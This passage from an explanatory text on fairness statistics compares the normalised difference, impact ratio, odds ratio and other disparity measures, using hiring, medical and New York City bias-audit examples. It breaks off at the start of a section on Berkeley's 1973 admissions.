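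Normalising can also magnify the effect of chance. In the German credit data, where 700 of the 1,000 customers are good risks, Bantilan's mean difference between the 37 citizens and the foreign workers was 0.199. The maximum possible difference, with every citizen a good risk, was 0.312, so the normalised difference is 0.64, compared with 0.08 between men and women. But the 0.64 is based on only 37 citizens, 33 of whom are good risks. If one of those 33 were a bad risk and one more foreign worker were a good risk, it would fall to 0.55. Bantilan's confidence interval, divided by 0.312, runs from 0.16 to 1.12, although the normalised difference cannot exceed 1.

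### Žliobaitė's simulation

To compare the measures, Žliobaitė generated artificial data with a known amount of discrimination. Her procedure has three steps.

1. Create 10,000 people and give each a random score between 0 and 1 and a random group, so that score and group are unrelated.
2. Pick a share s of these people at random. Within this share, reassign the group labels so that the highest scores all belong to the general group and the lowest all belong to the protected group.
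3. Accept the highest scorers among all 10,000 until the acceptance rate reaches a chosen level, then compute each measure.

She varied the size of the protected group, the acceptance rate and the share s, ran each setting 100 times and averaged the results. In her view, an ideal measure would equal s in every setting.

The normalised difference tracked s regardless of the group sizes and acceptance rate. The mean difference rose in a straight line with s, but its slope depended on both. Mutual information also depended on both, understated medium levels of discrimination and didn't show its direction. When the protected group made up 90% of the people and the acceptance rate was 90%, these last two measures stayed near zero even with everyone re-sorted (by calculation, 0.11 for the mean difference and 0.03 for normalised mutual information).

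The ratios both understated and overstated discrimination. In the same setting, the impact ratio is 0.89, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the acceptance rate is 10% and only a tenth of the people are re-sorted, the groups' rates are 19% and 9%, giving an impact ratio of 0.47 and an odds ratio of 2.4. Žliobaitė describes such results as high measured discrimination where the data contain almost none.

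She therefore recommends the normalised difference, or the plain mean difference if the groups and the outcomes are both fairly balanced. She advises against mutual information and all measures based on ratios. She also objects that ratios are lopsided, because a disadvantage to the protected group puts the impact ratio between 0 and 1, while an advantage can put it anywhere above 1. Taking logarithms answers this objection, because equal and opposite disparities then have equal and opposite values. For example, the logarithms of 0.67 and 1.5 are −0.41 and 0.41.

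### A result built into the test

The success of the normalised difference follows from the way the simulation defines discrimination. Among the re-sorted people, the general group has every possible advantage, so the gap is d_max. Among the rest, both groups have the same expected rate and the gap is 0. The re-sorted people make up a share s of each group, so

expected d = s × d_max + (1 − s) × 0 = s × d_max.

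Dividing by d_max necessarily returns s, whatever the group sizes and the acceptance rate. The simulation shows how far the other measures differ from s, but it can't show that s is the right definition of the amount of discrimination.

In some cases it would be. Suppose a company has many branches with similar applicants and the same hiring rate, and a fifth of the branches hire protected applicants only when they run out of general ones. The other branches ignore group membership. The normalised difference is then 0.20, the share of branches that discriminate. But rates of 19% and 9% could also come from a company where every branch turns away half of the protected applicants it would otherwise have hired. Few people would call that almost no discrimination.

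The recommended measure is also closer to the ratios than Žliobaitė's advice implies. With groups of equal size and an overall hiring rate below 50%, the normalised difference is

δ = (1 − r) / (1 + r),

where r is the impact ratio. An impact ratio of two-thirds gives 0.20, whether the rates are 60% and 40% or 6% and 4%. (At exactly 50%, the formula still holds.) Above 50%, the same kind of formula applies to the ratio of rejection rates. So for equal groups the normalised difference is a ratio on another scale, and it always uses the ratio for the less common outcome.

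### Four ways to put a group at a disadvantage

Each of the other measures also tracks a certain kind of discrimination perfectly. In the examples below, the two groups are equally large and equally well qualified. In all but the first example, the employer treats the general group correctly.

- **Some branches exclude the group.** A fifth of the branches hire protected applicants only when no general applicants are left. The normalised difference stays at 0.20.
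- **A fixed share of the group loses out.** Of every 100 protected applicants, 20 lose a job they would otherwise have got. The mean difference stays at 0.20.
- **A manager vetoes successful applicants.** The manager rejects a third of the protected applicants whom the company has already selected. The impact ratio stays at 0.67.
- **Assessors deduct points.** They subtract a fixed amount from every protected applicant's score. If scores follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, the odds ratio stays at 2.25.

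All four produce hiring rates of 60% and 40%, so we can't use those rates to tell them apart. They produce different rates when the employer becomes more or less selective.

| What the employer does | Protected group's rate when the general group's is 6% | When it is 60% | When it is 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of branches exclude the group | 4% | 40% | 94% |
| 20 in every 100 lose out | impossible | 40% | 76% |
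| Manager vetoes a third | 4% | 40% | 64% |
| Assessors deduct points | 2.8% | 40% | 91% |

If 6% of all applicants are hired, discrimination can't deprive 20 in every 100 protected applicants of a job, because only six would have got one without it. This is the drawback of treating a given gap in hiring rates as the same amount of discrimination whatever the overall rate.

The other measures can be very misleading when they don't match the mechanism of discrimination. As the general group's hiring rate rises from 60% to 96%, the manager keeps vetoing the same third of protected applicants, but the normalised difference rises from 0.20 to 0.80. In the company where a fifth of the branches exclude the group, the impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.98, as if the discrimination had almost stopped. Any claim that discrimination grew or shrank between two such situations depends on an assumption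 about how the harm arises, and an analyst makes that assumption by choosing a measure, knowingly or not.

An auditor may be able to test that view if an employer's records cover several job grades with different hiring rates, by checking which measure stays steady across the grades. A steady impact ratio would fit a veto, and a steady odds ratio would fit a deduction of points. The evidence would be only suggestive, because applicants for different grades may differ in qualifications and more than one mechanism may be at work.

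### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers also have to choose a measure when they apply a trial's result to patients with a different risk. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* proves that each of the usual measures captures a treatment's effect among people with given characteristics under a particular model. The model is additive for the risk difference, multiplicative for the risk ratio and logistic for the odds ratio.

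Its example is an imaginary trial of Russian roulette, where playing kills one person in six and researchers count deaths over 28 days. If the game kills someone who would have died of an illness in that time anyway, it doesn't add to the count. In a healthy population with a 1% death rate, playing raises the rate to 17.5%, a gap of 16.5 points. In a very sick population with a 70% death rate, playing raises it to 75%, a gap of 5 points. Survival is the favourable outcome, and playing reduces the share of survivors by a sixth in both populations, so the impact ratio is 0.83 in both. The manager's veto has the same effect, with a third in place of a sixth.

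The same paper still favours the difference. Among measures whose overall value is a weighted average of their values in the strata, only the difference can separate the treatment's effect from the underlying risk both within strata and overall. But this requires that the effect not depend on the underlying risk, and in Russian roulette the effect does depend on it. In the paper's real example, on drugs for high blood pressure, the ratio is steadier than the difference. The drugs cut the five-year risk of stroke by 40% both in patients with a risk of about 1.5% and in patients with a risk of about 20%, which is a difference of 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second.

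In a 1958 paper that *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022) calls a landmark, the Canadian physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps proposed the rule that reconciles these examples. She argued that the denominator should be the people the factor could have affected. A harmful factor can affect only those who would otherwise have been well, so researchers should compare the shares who stay well. They should compare the shares who fall ill when the factor is beneficial, because it can affect only people who would otherwise have fallen ill.

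Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, give the rule a causal basis. Suppose 1% of people have a gene that makes penicillin trigger a severe allergic reaction. If penicillin never prevents such reactions, and carriers are as likely as others to have one for some other reason, then 99% of the people who would have had no reaction without penicillin also have none with it. This is true in every population where 1% carry the gene, however common other allergies are.

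The choice of measure can change a medical decision. Huitfeldt and colleagues cite an Israeli study in which a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, by 3.2. For a patient with a 1% risk without the vaccine, applying that ratio gives a predicted risk of 3.2% with it. The same result can be expressed as the share of vaccinated people who avoided myocarditis divided by the share of unvaccinated people who did, which is 0.999973. Applying this ratio to the patient's 99% chance of avoiding myocarditis gives a predicted risk of 1.003%.

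The odds ratio has no comparable basis. Huitfeldt and colleagues prove that an equal share of susceptible people in two populations can't by itself keep the odds ratio equal, unless every other measure would be equal too. The case of the assessors who deduct points is compatible with this result, because the applicants who lose a job there would have scored just above the cut-off without the deduction, and their share changes whenever the employer moves the cut-off.

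For sex, Huitfeldt and colleagues find no reason to expect any measure to stay constant, and they add that Sheps reached the same conclusion. Their biological argument assumes a state that was normal during human evolution, such as not taking penicillin, and neither sex is the normal state. A study of discrimination would have to rely on knowledge of how the employer or lender decides instead of on biology. For example, a record of vetoes would justify using the ratio of hiring rates, but the rates alone can't.

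### Scanlan's argument about rare outcomes

James Scanlan, a lawyer in Washington, has argued since 1987 that nearly all researchers who study group differences misinterpret their measures. His central claim is that as an outcome becomes rarer, the ratio of two groups' rates of experiencing it tends to rise, while the ratio of their rates of avoiding it tends to move towards 1.

Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, illustrates this with a test that 20% of an advantaged group and 37% of a disadvantaged group fail. If the examiners keep the same scores but lower the pass mark until only 5% of the advantaged group fail, about 13% of the disadvantaged group will fail, assuming normally distributed scores. The ratio of the disadvantaged group's failure rate to the advantaged group's rises from 1.85 to 2.60, while the ratio of the advantaged group's pass rate to the disadvantaged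 group's falls from 1.27 to 1.09.

He thinks this has misled US regulators. They urged mortgage lenders to relax their criteria because minority applicants were much more likely to be turned down, but kept judging lenders by the ratio of rejection rates. Relaxing the criteria tends to raise that ratio, so the lenders who complied looked worse.

Scanlan's best illustration uses four employers. The measures in the table are calculated from his hiring rates, assuming equal group sizes for the normalised difference.

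| Employer | General group hired | Protected group hired | Mean difference | Impact ratio | Ratio of rejection rates | Odds ratio | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 9.0% | 0.11 | 0.45 | 1.14 | 2.53 | 0.38 |
| B | 40% | 22.6% | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.29 | 2.28 | 0.28 |
| C | 70% | 51.0% | 0.19 | 0.73 | 1.63 | 2.24 | 0.24 |
| D | 80% | 63.4% | 0.17 | 0.79 | 1.83 | 2.31 | 0.29 |

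The impact ratio ranks A as the worst employer and D as the best, while the ratio of rejection rates ranks D worst and A best. The mean difference ranks C worst and A best, and the odds ratio reverses that order. Scanlan built all four rows from the same two normal distributions, with averages half a standard deviation apart, and changed only the cut-off. He concludes that the rates give no reason to think any of the employers is more biased than another, and that a measure which suggests otherwise is flawed. The normalised difference also fails this test, since it is more than 50% larger for A than for C.

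His own measure recovers the distance between the two averages:

shift = z(p₀) − z(p₁),

where z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the population below it. The result is 0.5 for all four employers. For hiring rates of 60% and 40% it is 0.51, and for 6% and 4%, or 96% and 94%, it is 0.20. This is the model of the assessors who deduct points, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one. The two curves are similar, which is why the odds ratio varies so little across the four employers.

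The measure works well on some real data. In 2004, black Americans were 2.08 times as likely as white Americans to have an income below 125% of the poverty line and 2.48 times as likely to have one below 75% of it, but the shift was 0.54 at both thresholds. In a study of job applications, a criminal record cut the callback rate from 34% to 17% for white applicants and from 14% to 5% for black applicants. The record did more harm to black applicants when measured by the ratio of callback rates, but more to white applicants when measured by the ratio of the rates of not getting a callback. On Scanlan's measure, the effect was about the same for both groups, with a shift of 0.54 for white applicants and 0.56 for black applicants.

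Scanlan acknowledges that the underlying distributions are rarely known to be normal. A more basic problem is that his test is circular in the same way as Žliobaitė's. He defines equal bias as an equal shift between normal distributions, which only his measure recovers exactly. If the four employers had instead vetoed protected applicants they had already selected, A would have vetoed 55% of them and D 21%, and the impact ratio would have ranked the employers correctly. Scanlan's insistence that there can be only one truth about which employer is more biased is a fair argument against picking whichever measure is convenient, but two hiring rates per employer aren't enough to find that truth.

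### Replies from health researchers

Much of the debate has been about health. When a disease becomes rarer or more common in both groups, the relative and absolute gaps between them often move in opposite directions. *Measuring health disparities* (Moonesinghe and Beckles, 2015) describes this pattern, and *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* (Harper, King and colleagues, 2010) gives two American examples.

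| Outcome and period | Worse-off group | Better-off group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer deaths per 100,000 men, 1990 | 78 (black) | 36 (white) | 42.3 | 2.18 |
| Prostate cancer deaths per 100,000 men, 2005 | 54 (black) | 23 (white) | 31.3 | 2.38 |
| Obesity among men, 1976–80 | 13.8% (less educated) | 8.6% (more educated) | 5.2 points | 1.60 |
| Obesity among men, 1988–94 | 24.1% (less educated) | 17.1% (more educated) | 7.0 points | 1.41 |

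The difference shrank and the ratio grew for prostate cancer, while the reverse happened for obesity. Harper and colleagues regard the choice between the two measures as a value judgment. They argue that someone who uses only the ratio implicitly holds that equality matters regardless of how many people fall ill. In their hypothetical example, if prostate cancer death rates dropped to 2.2 for black men and 1.0 for white men, the ratio would be about the same as in 1990, although almost nobody would die of the disease.

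Scanlan calls this the value judgment fallacy because, he argues, whether the forces that make one group die more often grew stronger is a question of fact. On his measure they grew slightly, from about 0.22 in 1990 to 0.24 in 2005. But that result depends on the shape of the normal curve more than three standard deviations from its centre, where there is little reason to trust the curve. The two sides are also answering different questions, since the number of additional deaths among black men fell by 11 per 100,000, which matters to the people concerned whatever happened to the forces behind it.

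Asada (2010), in *On the choice of absolute or relative inequality measures*, objects to Harper and colleagues on other grounds. She argues that the choice between absolute and relative measures doesn't depend on whether equality matters in itself, because in almost all real comparisons between populations both are influenced by how healthy each group is.

In *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007) compared poor and rich households in 43 low- and middle-income countries to test how strongly the measures depend on the overall rate. The ratio of child death rates tended to be higher where fewer children died, as Scanlan predicts, but there were clear exceptions, such as Kazakhstan, which had 48 deaths per 1,000 births and a ratio of only 1.01. Counting the opposite outcome did not simply reverse the ranking of countries.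 The rankings by the two ratios had a correlation of 0.40 for immunisation, and the correlation was clearly negative (−0.47) only for skilled help at birth.

Eikemo, Skalická and Avendano (2009), in *Variations in relative health inequalities*, found that in European data the ratio between education groups tended to be smaller where the outcome was more common. The correlations were moderate, ranging from about −0.2 for poor health to −0.4 for deaths. The relationship was strongest where the outcome was common and disappeared among groups in which fewer than half the people reported poor health.

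These results refute the idea that relative gaps must widen as health improves. They are weaker evidence against Scanlan's narrower claim about how the ratio changes when the underlying inequality stays the same. Inequality varies between countries for many reasons, and that variation can hide the effect of the overall rate. Scanlan says the pattern won't appear in every comparison.

Houweling and colleagues also point out that both measures have ceilings, and that a small gap may reflect a low ceiling. The gap in skilled help at birth between women in the richest 40% and the poorest 40% of households was 17 percentage points in Bangladesh and 48 in India. But only 8% of births in Bangladesh had such help, compared with 34% in India. If births were spread evenly over the wealth groups, the largest possible gap would be 20 points in Bangladesh and 85 in India. Dividing each gap by its maximum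 gives a normalised difference of about 85% in Bangladesh and 56% in India, which reverses the ranking.

Their safest advice is to compare populations with similar overall rates. In Malawi and Peru, for example, about 55% of births had skilled help, but the gap was 23 points in Malawi and 60 in Peru. With two groups, the disagreement disappears if the populations have the same overall rate q and the same group sizes. The groups' rates are then q + w₁d and q − w₀d, so a larger gap d in favour of the general group means a higher rate for that group and a lower one for the protected group. Every measure in this section therefore ranks the two populations in the same order.

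## Attributes and outcomes with more than two categories

The mean difference, the impact ratio and the odds ratio each compare two rates. Seven ethnic categories have seven rates, so an analyst must decide which to compare and how to combine the results. Both decisions affect how large the disparity appears, although the arithmetic is simple and Žliobaitė calls the extension straightforward.

### Which groups to compare

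Žliobaitė lists three schemes for k groups.

| Scheme | Number of comparisons | With 7 groups | With 14 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | k(k − 1)/2 | 21 | 91 |
| Each group against everyone else | k | 7 | 14 |
| Each group against a reference group | k − 1 | 6 | 13 |

New York City's rules for Local Law 144 (*§ 5-301 Bias Audit*) include an example in which a hypothetical tool screens résumés and selects some of the applicants. The table below uses the counts from that example and its ratios of each group's selection rate to the white rate, which is the highest. The last two columns use other reference points.

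| Group | Selected / applicants | Rate | Ratio to white rate | Gap from everyone else, in points | Ratio to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 204 / 408 | 50.0% | 0.97 | +1.7 | 1.03 |
| White | 412 / 797 | 51.7% | 1.00 | +4.6 | 1.07 |
| Black | 170 / 390 | 43.6% | 0.84 | −5.8 | 0.90 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 52 / 119 | 43.7% | 0.85 | −5.1 | 0.90 |
| Asian | 302 / 616 | 49.0% | 0.95 | +0.7 | 1.01 |
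| Native American | 18 / 41 | 43.9% | 0.85 | −4.7 | 0.90 |
| Two or more races | 96 / 213 | 45.1% | 0.87 | −3.8 | 0.93 |

Black applicants rank lowest with any reference point, but their rate is 8.1 points below that of white applicants, 5.8 below everyone else's and 4.9 below the overall rate. The gap shrinks because "everyone else" includes other groups with low rates, and the overall rate also includes Black applicants themselves. If a group makes up a share w of all applicants, its gap from the overall rate is (1 − w) times its gap from everyone else. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) note in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that the choice between everyone else and the overall rate hardly matters for a small group. It matters a great deal when the group is large, as in the hiring example, where the two groups are the same size. The protected group's rate there is 0.67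 times the general group's rate but 0.80 times the overall rate, which is exactly four-fifths.

Žliobaitė lists the ratio of a group's rate to the overall rate as the "elift ratio". Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, call it the mean ratio. They compute it for every group, for both acceptances and rejections, and keep the lowest value. Because it counts both outcomes, the measure doesn't depend on which one the analyst chooses, unlike the impact ratio. For two groups of the same size, hiring rates of 60% and 40%, 6% and 4%, or 96% and 94% all give 0.80, and the measure equals 1 minus the normalised difference.

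Comparing every pair of rates is rarely necessary. The largest gap is always between the highest and lowest rates, so comparing each group with the most favoured one finds it in six comparisons instead of 21. The same six comparisons also find the smallest impact ratio and the largest odds ratio, which here is 1.38, between white and Black applicants. Logistic regression also uses a reference group and gives one odds ratio for each of the other six groups. Choosing a different reference group changes all six numbers, but the odds ratio between any two groups can still be calculated from them.

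The city's tables give different counts for Hispanic applicants. The table by race has 204 selected out of 408, or 50%. The table by race and sex has 90 of 205 men and 82 of 190 women, or 172 of 395 in total (43.5%). The counts by race and sex match the totals for men and women, so the 50% is probably wrong. At 43.5%, Hispanic applicants would have the lowest rate of the seven groups instead of the second highest. The calculations by race below use the table as printed.

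### Combining the comparisons

After talking to legal experts, Žliobaitė recommends reporting the largest disparity as the final score. She mentions a sum weighted by group size as an alternative, which needs absolute values because the weighted gaps from the overall rate always add up to 0. In the city's table, the tool selected 34 more white, Hispanic and Asian applicants than it would have at the overall rate, and 34 fewer from the other four groups. The weighted sum of absolute gaps is 2.7 points, and the largest gap is 8.1 points.

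The weighted sum describes the typical applicant's situation, and the largest gap describes the worst-treated group. As with mutual information, weighting can nearly hide severe treatment of a small group. Ferrara and colleagues discuss a measure by Michael Kearns and colleagues that multiplies each group's gap from everyone else by the group's share of the population, and quote the criticism that it may fail to protect small groups. The city's table by race and sex includes 17 Native American women. If the tool rejected all of them, their gap would be 48 points, but their weighted gap would be only 0.3. The weighted gap for Black men, whose actual rate is 6 points below everyone else's, would be about 0.5.

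Aghaei, Azizi and Vayanos (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees for Non-Discriminative Decision-Making*, add up the gaps without weights. Their Disparate Impact Discrimination Index is

DIDI = Σ_y Σ_a |P(y) − P(y | a)|,

where y runs over all outcomes and a over all groups. In the hiring example, each group's hiring rate is 0.10 from the overall rate, and so is its rejection rate, so the index is 4 × 0.10 = 0.40.

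The index is a sum, not an average, so it grows with the number of groups. Randomly splitting each group in the hiring example into two halves with the same hiring rate would double the index to 0.80 without changing any hiring decision. The index works as a penalty for training models on one dataset, as Aghaei and colleagues use it, but it isn't suitable for comparing disparities by sex with disparities by ethnicity.

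For numeric outcomes, the index adds up the distances between each group's average and the overall average. In the loans example, where one group pays 5% and the other pays 3% or 7%, the index is 0 because both groups average 5%. Aghaei and colleagues acknowledge that whole distributions should match, but say that requiring this would make their models computationally intractable.

### Measures that need no pairing

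Mutual information, which doesn't require choosing how to compare groups, is 0.0028 bits for the city's seven groups. Chance alone would account for about 0.0017 bits of this on average.

Cramér's V does the same job on a scale from 0 to 1. It starts from the chi-square statistic, which adds up the squared differences between the actual counts and those expected under independence, each divided by the expected count:

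V = √[χ² / (N(C − 1))].

N is the number of people and C is the number of groups or the number of outcomes, whichever is smaller. For the city's table, χ² is 9.9 and N is 2,584, so V = 0.06. In the hiring example V is 0.20, the same as the correlation. When an employer hires 40%, 40% and 70% of three equally large groups, the correlation depends on how the analyst numbers the groups, but V is always 0.28.

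*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) uses V to measure how strongly the treatments a policy assigns depend on people's protected group. It adds a Bayes factor, which can provide evidence that treatment is equal, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find a difference. The related phi coefficient omits the division by C − 1 and is easily confused with V when both variables have more than two categories. In an image-classification experiment in *Evaluating Model Bias Requires Characterizing its Mistakes* (2024), V was 0.670 and phi was 0.948 on the same data.

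Published labels for the size of V can also mislead. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2023), in *Equal Confusion Fairness*, adapt a conventional scale on which, for a yes-or-no outcome, an association is small from 0.10, moderate from 0.30 and strong from 0.50. The association in the hiring example would count as small, even though the example fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin. Gursoy and Kakadiaris advise caution with such labels.

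Neither V nor the chi-square test shows which groups differ. To find them, Gursoy and Kakadiaris compute a residual for each cell of the table, which is the difference between the actual and expected counts divided by its standard error. The residuals for selected applicants are −2.1 for Black applicants and 2.1 for white applicants. Because there are many cells to check, they suggest treating a residual as significant only if it is above about 3.3 or below about −3.3, or dividing the usual 5% significance level by the number of cells. No group here meets either standard. For a yes-or-no outcome, these residuals are equivalent to comparing each group with everyone else, so finding out who is worse off still requires comparing groups.

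The correlation ratio, η, is the counterpart of V for numeric outcomes. Its square is the share of the outcome's variance that lies between the group averages:

η² = Σ w_a (ȳ_a − ȳ)² / σ_Y²,

where w_a is the share of people in group a, ȳ_a is that group's average outcome, ȳ is the overall average and σ_Y² is the total variance. Suppose three equally large groups pay average interest rates of 4%, 5% and 6%, with a standard deviation of one point within each group. The variance between the averages is 0.67 and the total variance is 1.67, so η² = 0.40 and η = 0.63. For a yes-or-no outcome, η equals V.

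Like other measures based on averages, η is 0 in the loans example. Engineers who study how a system's output depends on its inputs call η² a Sobol' index. They also use a version that compares whole distributions, the Cramér–von Mises index. It computes the same share of variance for whether the outcome is at most t, then combines the results over all values of t. In the loans example it is 0.33. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) applies this index to a model that predicts income from census data. The paper compares it with a second version that isolates each variable's direct influence, and finds that sex has an important influence through its links with other variables.

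### Splitting the groups by sex

The city's second table divides the seven groups by sex, which makes 14 groups. White men have the highest rate, 52.2% (215 of 412), and Native American women have the lowest, 41.2% (7 of 17). The lowest impact ratio falls from 0.84 to 0.79, below the four-fifths threshold.

That result depends on one person. The ratio for Native American women would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of them, and 0.68 if it had selected one fewer. In the first case, Black men would have had the lowest ratio, at 0.81. One more selection among the 226 Black men would have raised their ratio by less than 0.01. A tool that ignored race and sex and selected 47.5% of applicants, the overall rate in this table, would pick seven or fewer of the 17 Native American women about two times in five.

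Native American women make up 0.7% of the applicants, so an auditor may leave them out of the impact ratios under the city's 2% rule. All the other ratios are above 0.8, so the audit contains a ratio below that threshold only if the auditor includes this group of 17. Even if the auditor leaves them out, the summary must report the group's size and selection rate.

Ferrara and colleagues propose testing each group against everyone else and reporting an interval with every gap. They use the standard large-sample formula when all four counts (accepted and rejected, inside and outside the group) are at least 30. For smaller counts, they use a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all rates as equally likely and updates on the data. For the 17 women, this gives a 95% interval from about 26 points below everyone else to 17 points above, so the data are compatible with both severe discrimination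 and a substantial advantage.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculate when a group is too small for their test to detect a disadvantage. If a model rejects half of the population, it must reject at least nine members of a group of ten for the disadvantage to be significant at the 5% level. If it rejects 90% of the population, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. In a smaller group than that, no pattern of decisions would be significant, so a non-significant result is not evidence of equal treatment.

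### Why many groups make disparities look larger

Chance makes some groups' rates too high and others' too low, and the largest gap compares the highest rate with the lowest. Suppose an employer selects half of 1,400 applicants without regard to group. With two equal groups, the expected gap is about 2 percentage points. With seven it is about 10 points, and with 14 it is about 17. A gap of 17 points around a 50% rate corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.71, so with 14 groups this employer would often fail the four-fifths rule.

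*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examines six ways of summarising differences between many groups, including the largest difference, the largest ratio, the average distance from the mean and the variance. Its simulations divided 5,000 people equally into between 5 and 150 groups, with true rates evenly spaced from a lower limit, which varied between settings, to 0.9. All six summaries were too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. Someone comparing disparities across 40 language groups and 15 age groups could therefore conclude that the disparity by language was larger when the true disparities were the same.

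For the variance, Lum and colleagues give the exact size of the error:

expected observed variance = true variance + average of σ_k²,

where σ_k² is the sampling variance of group k's rate. For a favourable rate p_k in a group of n_k people, the analyst can estimate it as p_k(1 − p_k)/n_k. Subtracting the average of these estimates from the observed variance corrects the error, and a negative result counts as 0. William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954 for a different purpose. The table applies it to New York's example.

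| | 7 groups, by race | 14 groups, by race and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Highest minus lowest rate | 8.1 points | 11.0 points |
| Disparate Impact Discrimination Index | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Cramér's V | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Typical V from chance alone | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Observed variance of the rates | 0.0012 | 0.0013 |
| Average sampling variance | 0.0016 | 0.0034 |
| Corrected variance | 0 | 0 |

All the uncorrected summaries rise when the analyst splits the groups by sex, and the index doubles. The corrected variance is 0 with and without the split, so by this measure the groups differ no more than they would by chance.

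This doesn't prove that the tool treats everyone equally. The correction gives every group the same weight, so the 41 Native American applicants account for more than half of the average sampling variance in the first column and can hide a difference between larger groups. If only white and Black applicants are compared, chance would produce a gap of at least 8.1 points less than 1% of the time. That would be strong evidence if the auditor had planned only this comparison, but it is much weaker if the auditor picked the largest of 21 gaps.

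Lum and colleagues also found that bootstrapping makes even the corrected variance too high, because each new sample drawn from the data adds a second round of sampling noise. In simulations where all groups had the same true rate, the resulting 95% intervals never contained the true variance of 0. Subtracting both rounds of noise gave intervals that contained it 93% to 99.7% of the time, depending on the setting.

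The double correction also changed a conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, and compared the share of actual high earners it identified in each of five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences by both race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included 0.

To account for noise in each group's result, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) defines a group's "significant excess" as the distance from 0 to the nearer end of the confidence interval for its gap, or 0 if the interval includes 0. In the city's table by race, the interval for Black applicants runs from 11.2 to 0.5 points below everyone else, so their excess is 0.5 points out of a gap of 5.8. The excess for Native American applicants is 0. The score protects against false alarms, but it can give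 a badly treated small group the same 0 as a well-treated one, so it should be reported with the gap and the group's size.

### Outcomes in several ordered categories

Cramér's V and mutual information do not account for the order of outcomes such as gold, silver and bronze status, so the AUC and the proportional-odds model suit such outcomes better. The proportional-odds model extends easily to seven groups, with one odds ratio comparing each of the other six groups with the reference group.

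The AUC is less convenient because it may not put the groups in a consistent order. Suppose three groups have three members each, with scores of 2, 4 and 9 in group A, 1, 6 and 8 in group B, and 3, 5 and 7 in group C. A random member of A outscores a random member of B with probability 5/9. The probability is the same that B outscores C and that C outscores A. No group is the most favoured, so comparisons with a single reference group miss one of the three gaps. Comparing each group with everyone else misses all three, because the AUC is 0.5 every time. Only comparing every pair is sure to find the largest disparity in AUC.

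### Outcomes in several unordered categories

If the categories have no order, the analyst can turn each into a yes-or-no outcome, such as "graduate" or "not graduate", and compute the gap between groups for each. *Evaluating Model Bias Requires Characterizing its Mistakes* calculates each category's gap by subtracting the lowest group rate from the highest, and keeps the largest gap.

Grazioso and colleagues define the measure the same way and test what happens when an auditor looks at only one category. They sorted people in US census records into three classes by income and education, trained a model to predict the class, and compared the predictions for men and women.

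| Class | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|
| Low income, low education | 0.05 |
| Low income, high education | 0.32 |
| High income | 0.27 |

An auditor who checked only the first class would report 0.05 instead of 0.32. Grazioso and colleagues conclude that reducing outcomes to yes-or-no questions is unreliable. For this measure, however, the largest of the three gaps equals the value their method gives, so the error comes from checking only one class.

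The two approaches did differ on a second dataset, about whether students drop out, stay enrolled or graduate. With students grouped by gender and by whether they came from abroad, the largest average gap for any single category was 0.41, but the full measure was 0.48. Grazioso and colleagues calculated the full measure by dividing the data into ten parts, taking the largest gap in each part and averaging the ten results. The category with the largest gap must have varied between parts, which made this average higher than the largest average gap for any single category. Sampling noise in small groups, the problem that Lum and colleagues describe, probably explains at least some of that variation.

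The largest gap also may not be where the harm is. In the census example, the middle-class gap of 0.32 is the sum of the other two gaps, so the model placed one sex more often in both the high-income class and the class with low income and low education. The 0.32 combines an advantage and a disadvantage, which are visible only in the separate signed gaps.

In other cases no category is better than another. The Rules of the City of New York give the example of a tool that sorts candidates into "leadership styles". The auditor must compute all 23 impact ratios (2 by sex, 7 by race and 14 by both) for each style, or 92 for four styles.

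Suppose a tool assigns three styles to two equally large groups.

| Style | General group | Protected group | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Collaborative | 30% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Analytical | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |

V is 0.22, mutual information is 0.036 bits and the Disparate Impact Discrimination Index is 0.40, so the styles depend on group. Each group has a ratio of 0.60 for one style, well below four-fifths. But if the employer uses the styles only to choose training courses of equal value, the outcome isn't polar in Žliobaitė's sense and the difference may harm nobody.

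If the employer promotes 40% of directive candidates and 10% of the others, it promotes 25% of the general group and 19% of the protected group, an impact ratio of 0.76. If it promotes the same share of candidates with each style, the ratio is 1. The table of styles is identical in both cases, so an auditor has to measure promotions to find out whether the tool puts anyone at a disadvantage.

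## What no absolute measure can show

People often get from a disparity to a finding of discrimination in three steps.

1. Two groups' outcomes differ.
2. They would not have differed if the decision-maker had ignored group membership.
3. Therefore the decision-maker discriminated.

An absolute measure can show that outcomes differ between groups, but not that the protected attribute caused the difference. That is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and a file with only two columns, protected attribute and outcome, contains no evidence for it. The measure also doesn't support two other common inferences, that a neutral value means the decision-maker didn't discriminate and that a disparity between groups means a particular person was discriminated against. According to *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, criteria based only on observed data can't resolve questions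 of fairness conclusively, even if the data include people's other characteristics.

### Berkeley, 1973

The University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied to its graduate programmes for autumn 1973, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The table shows the six largest departments, with men as the general group.

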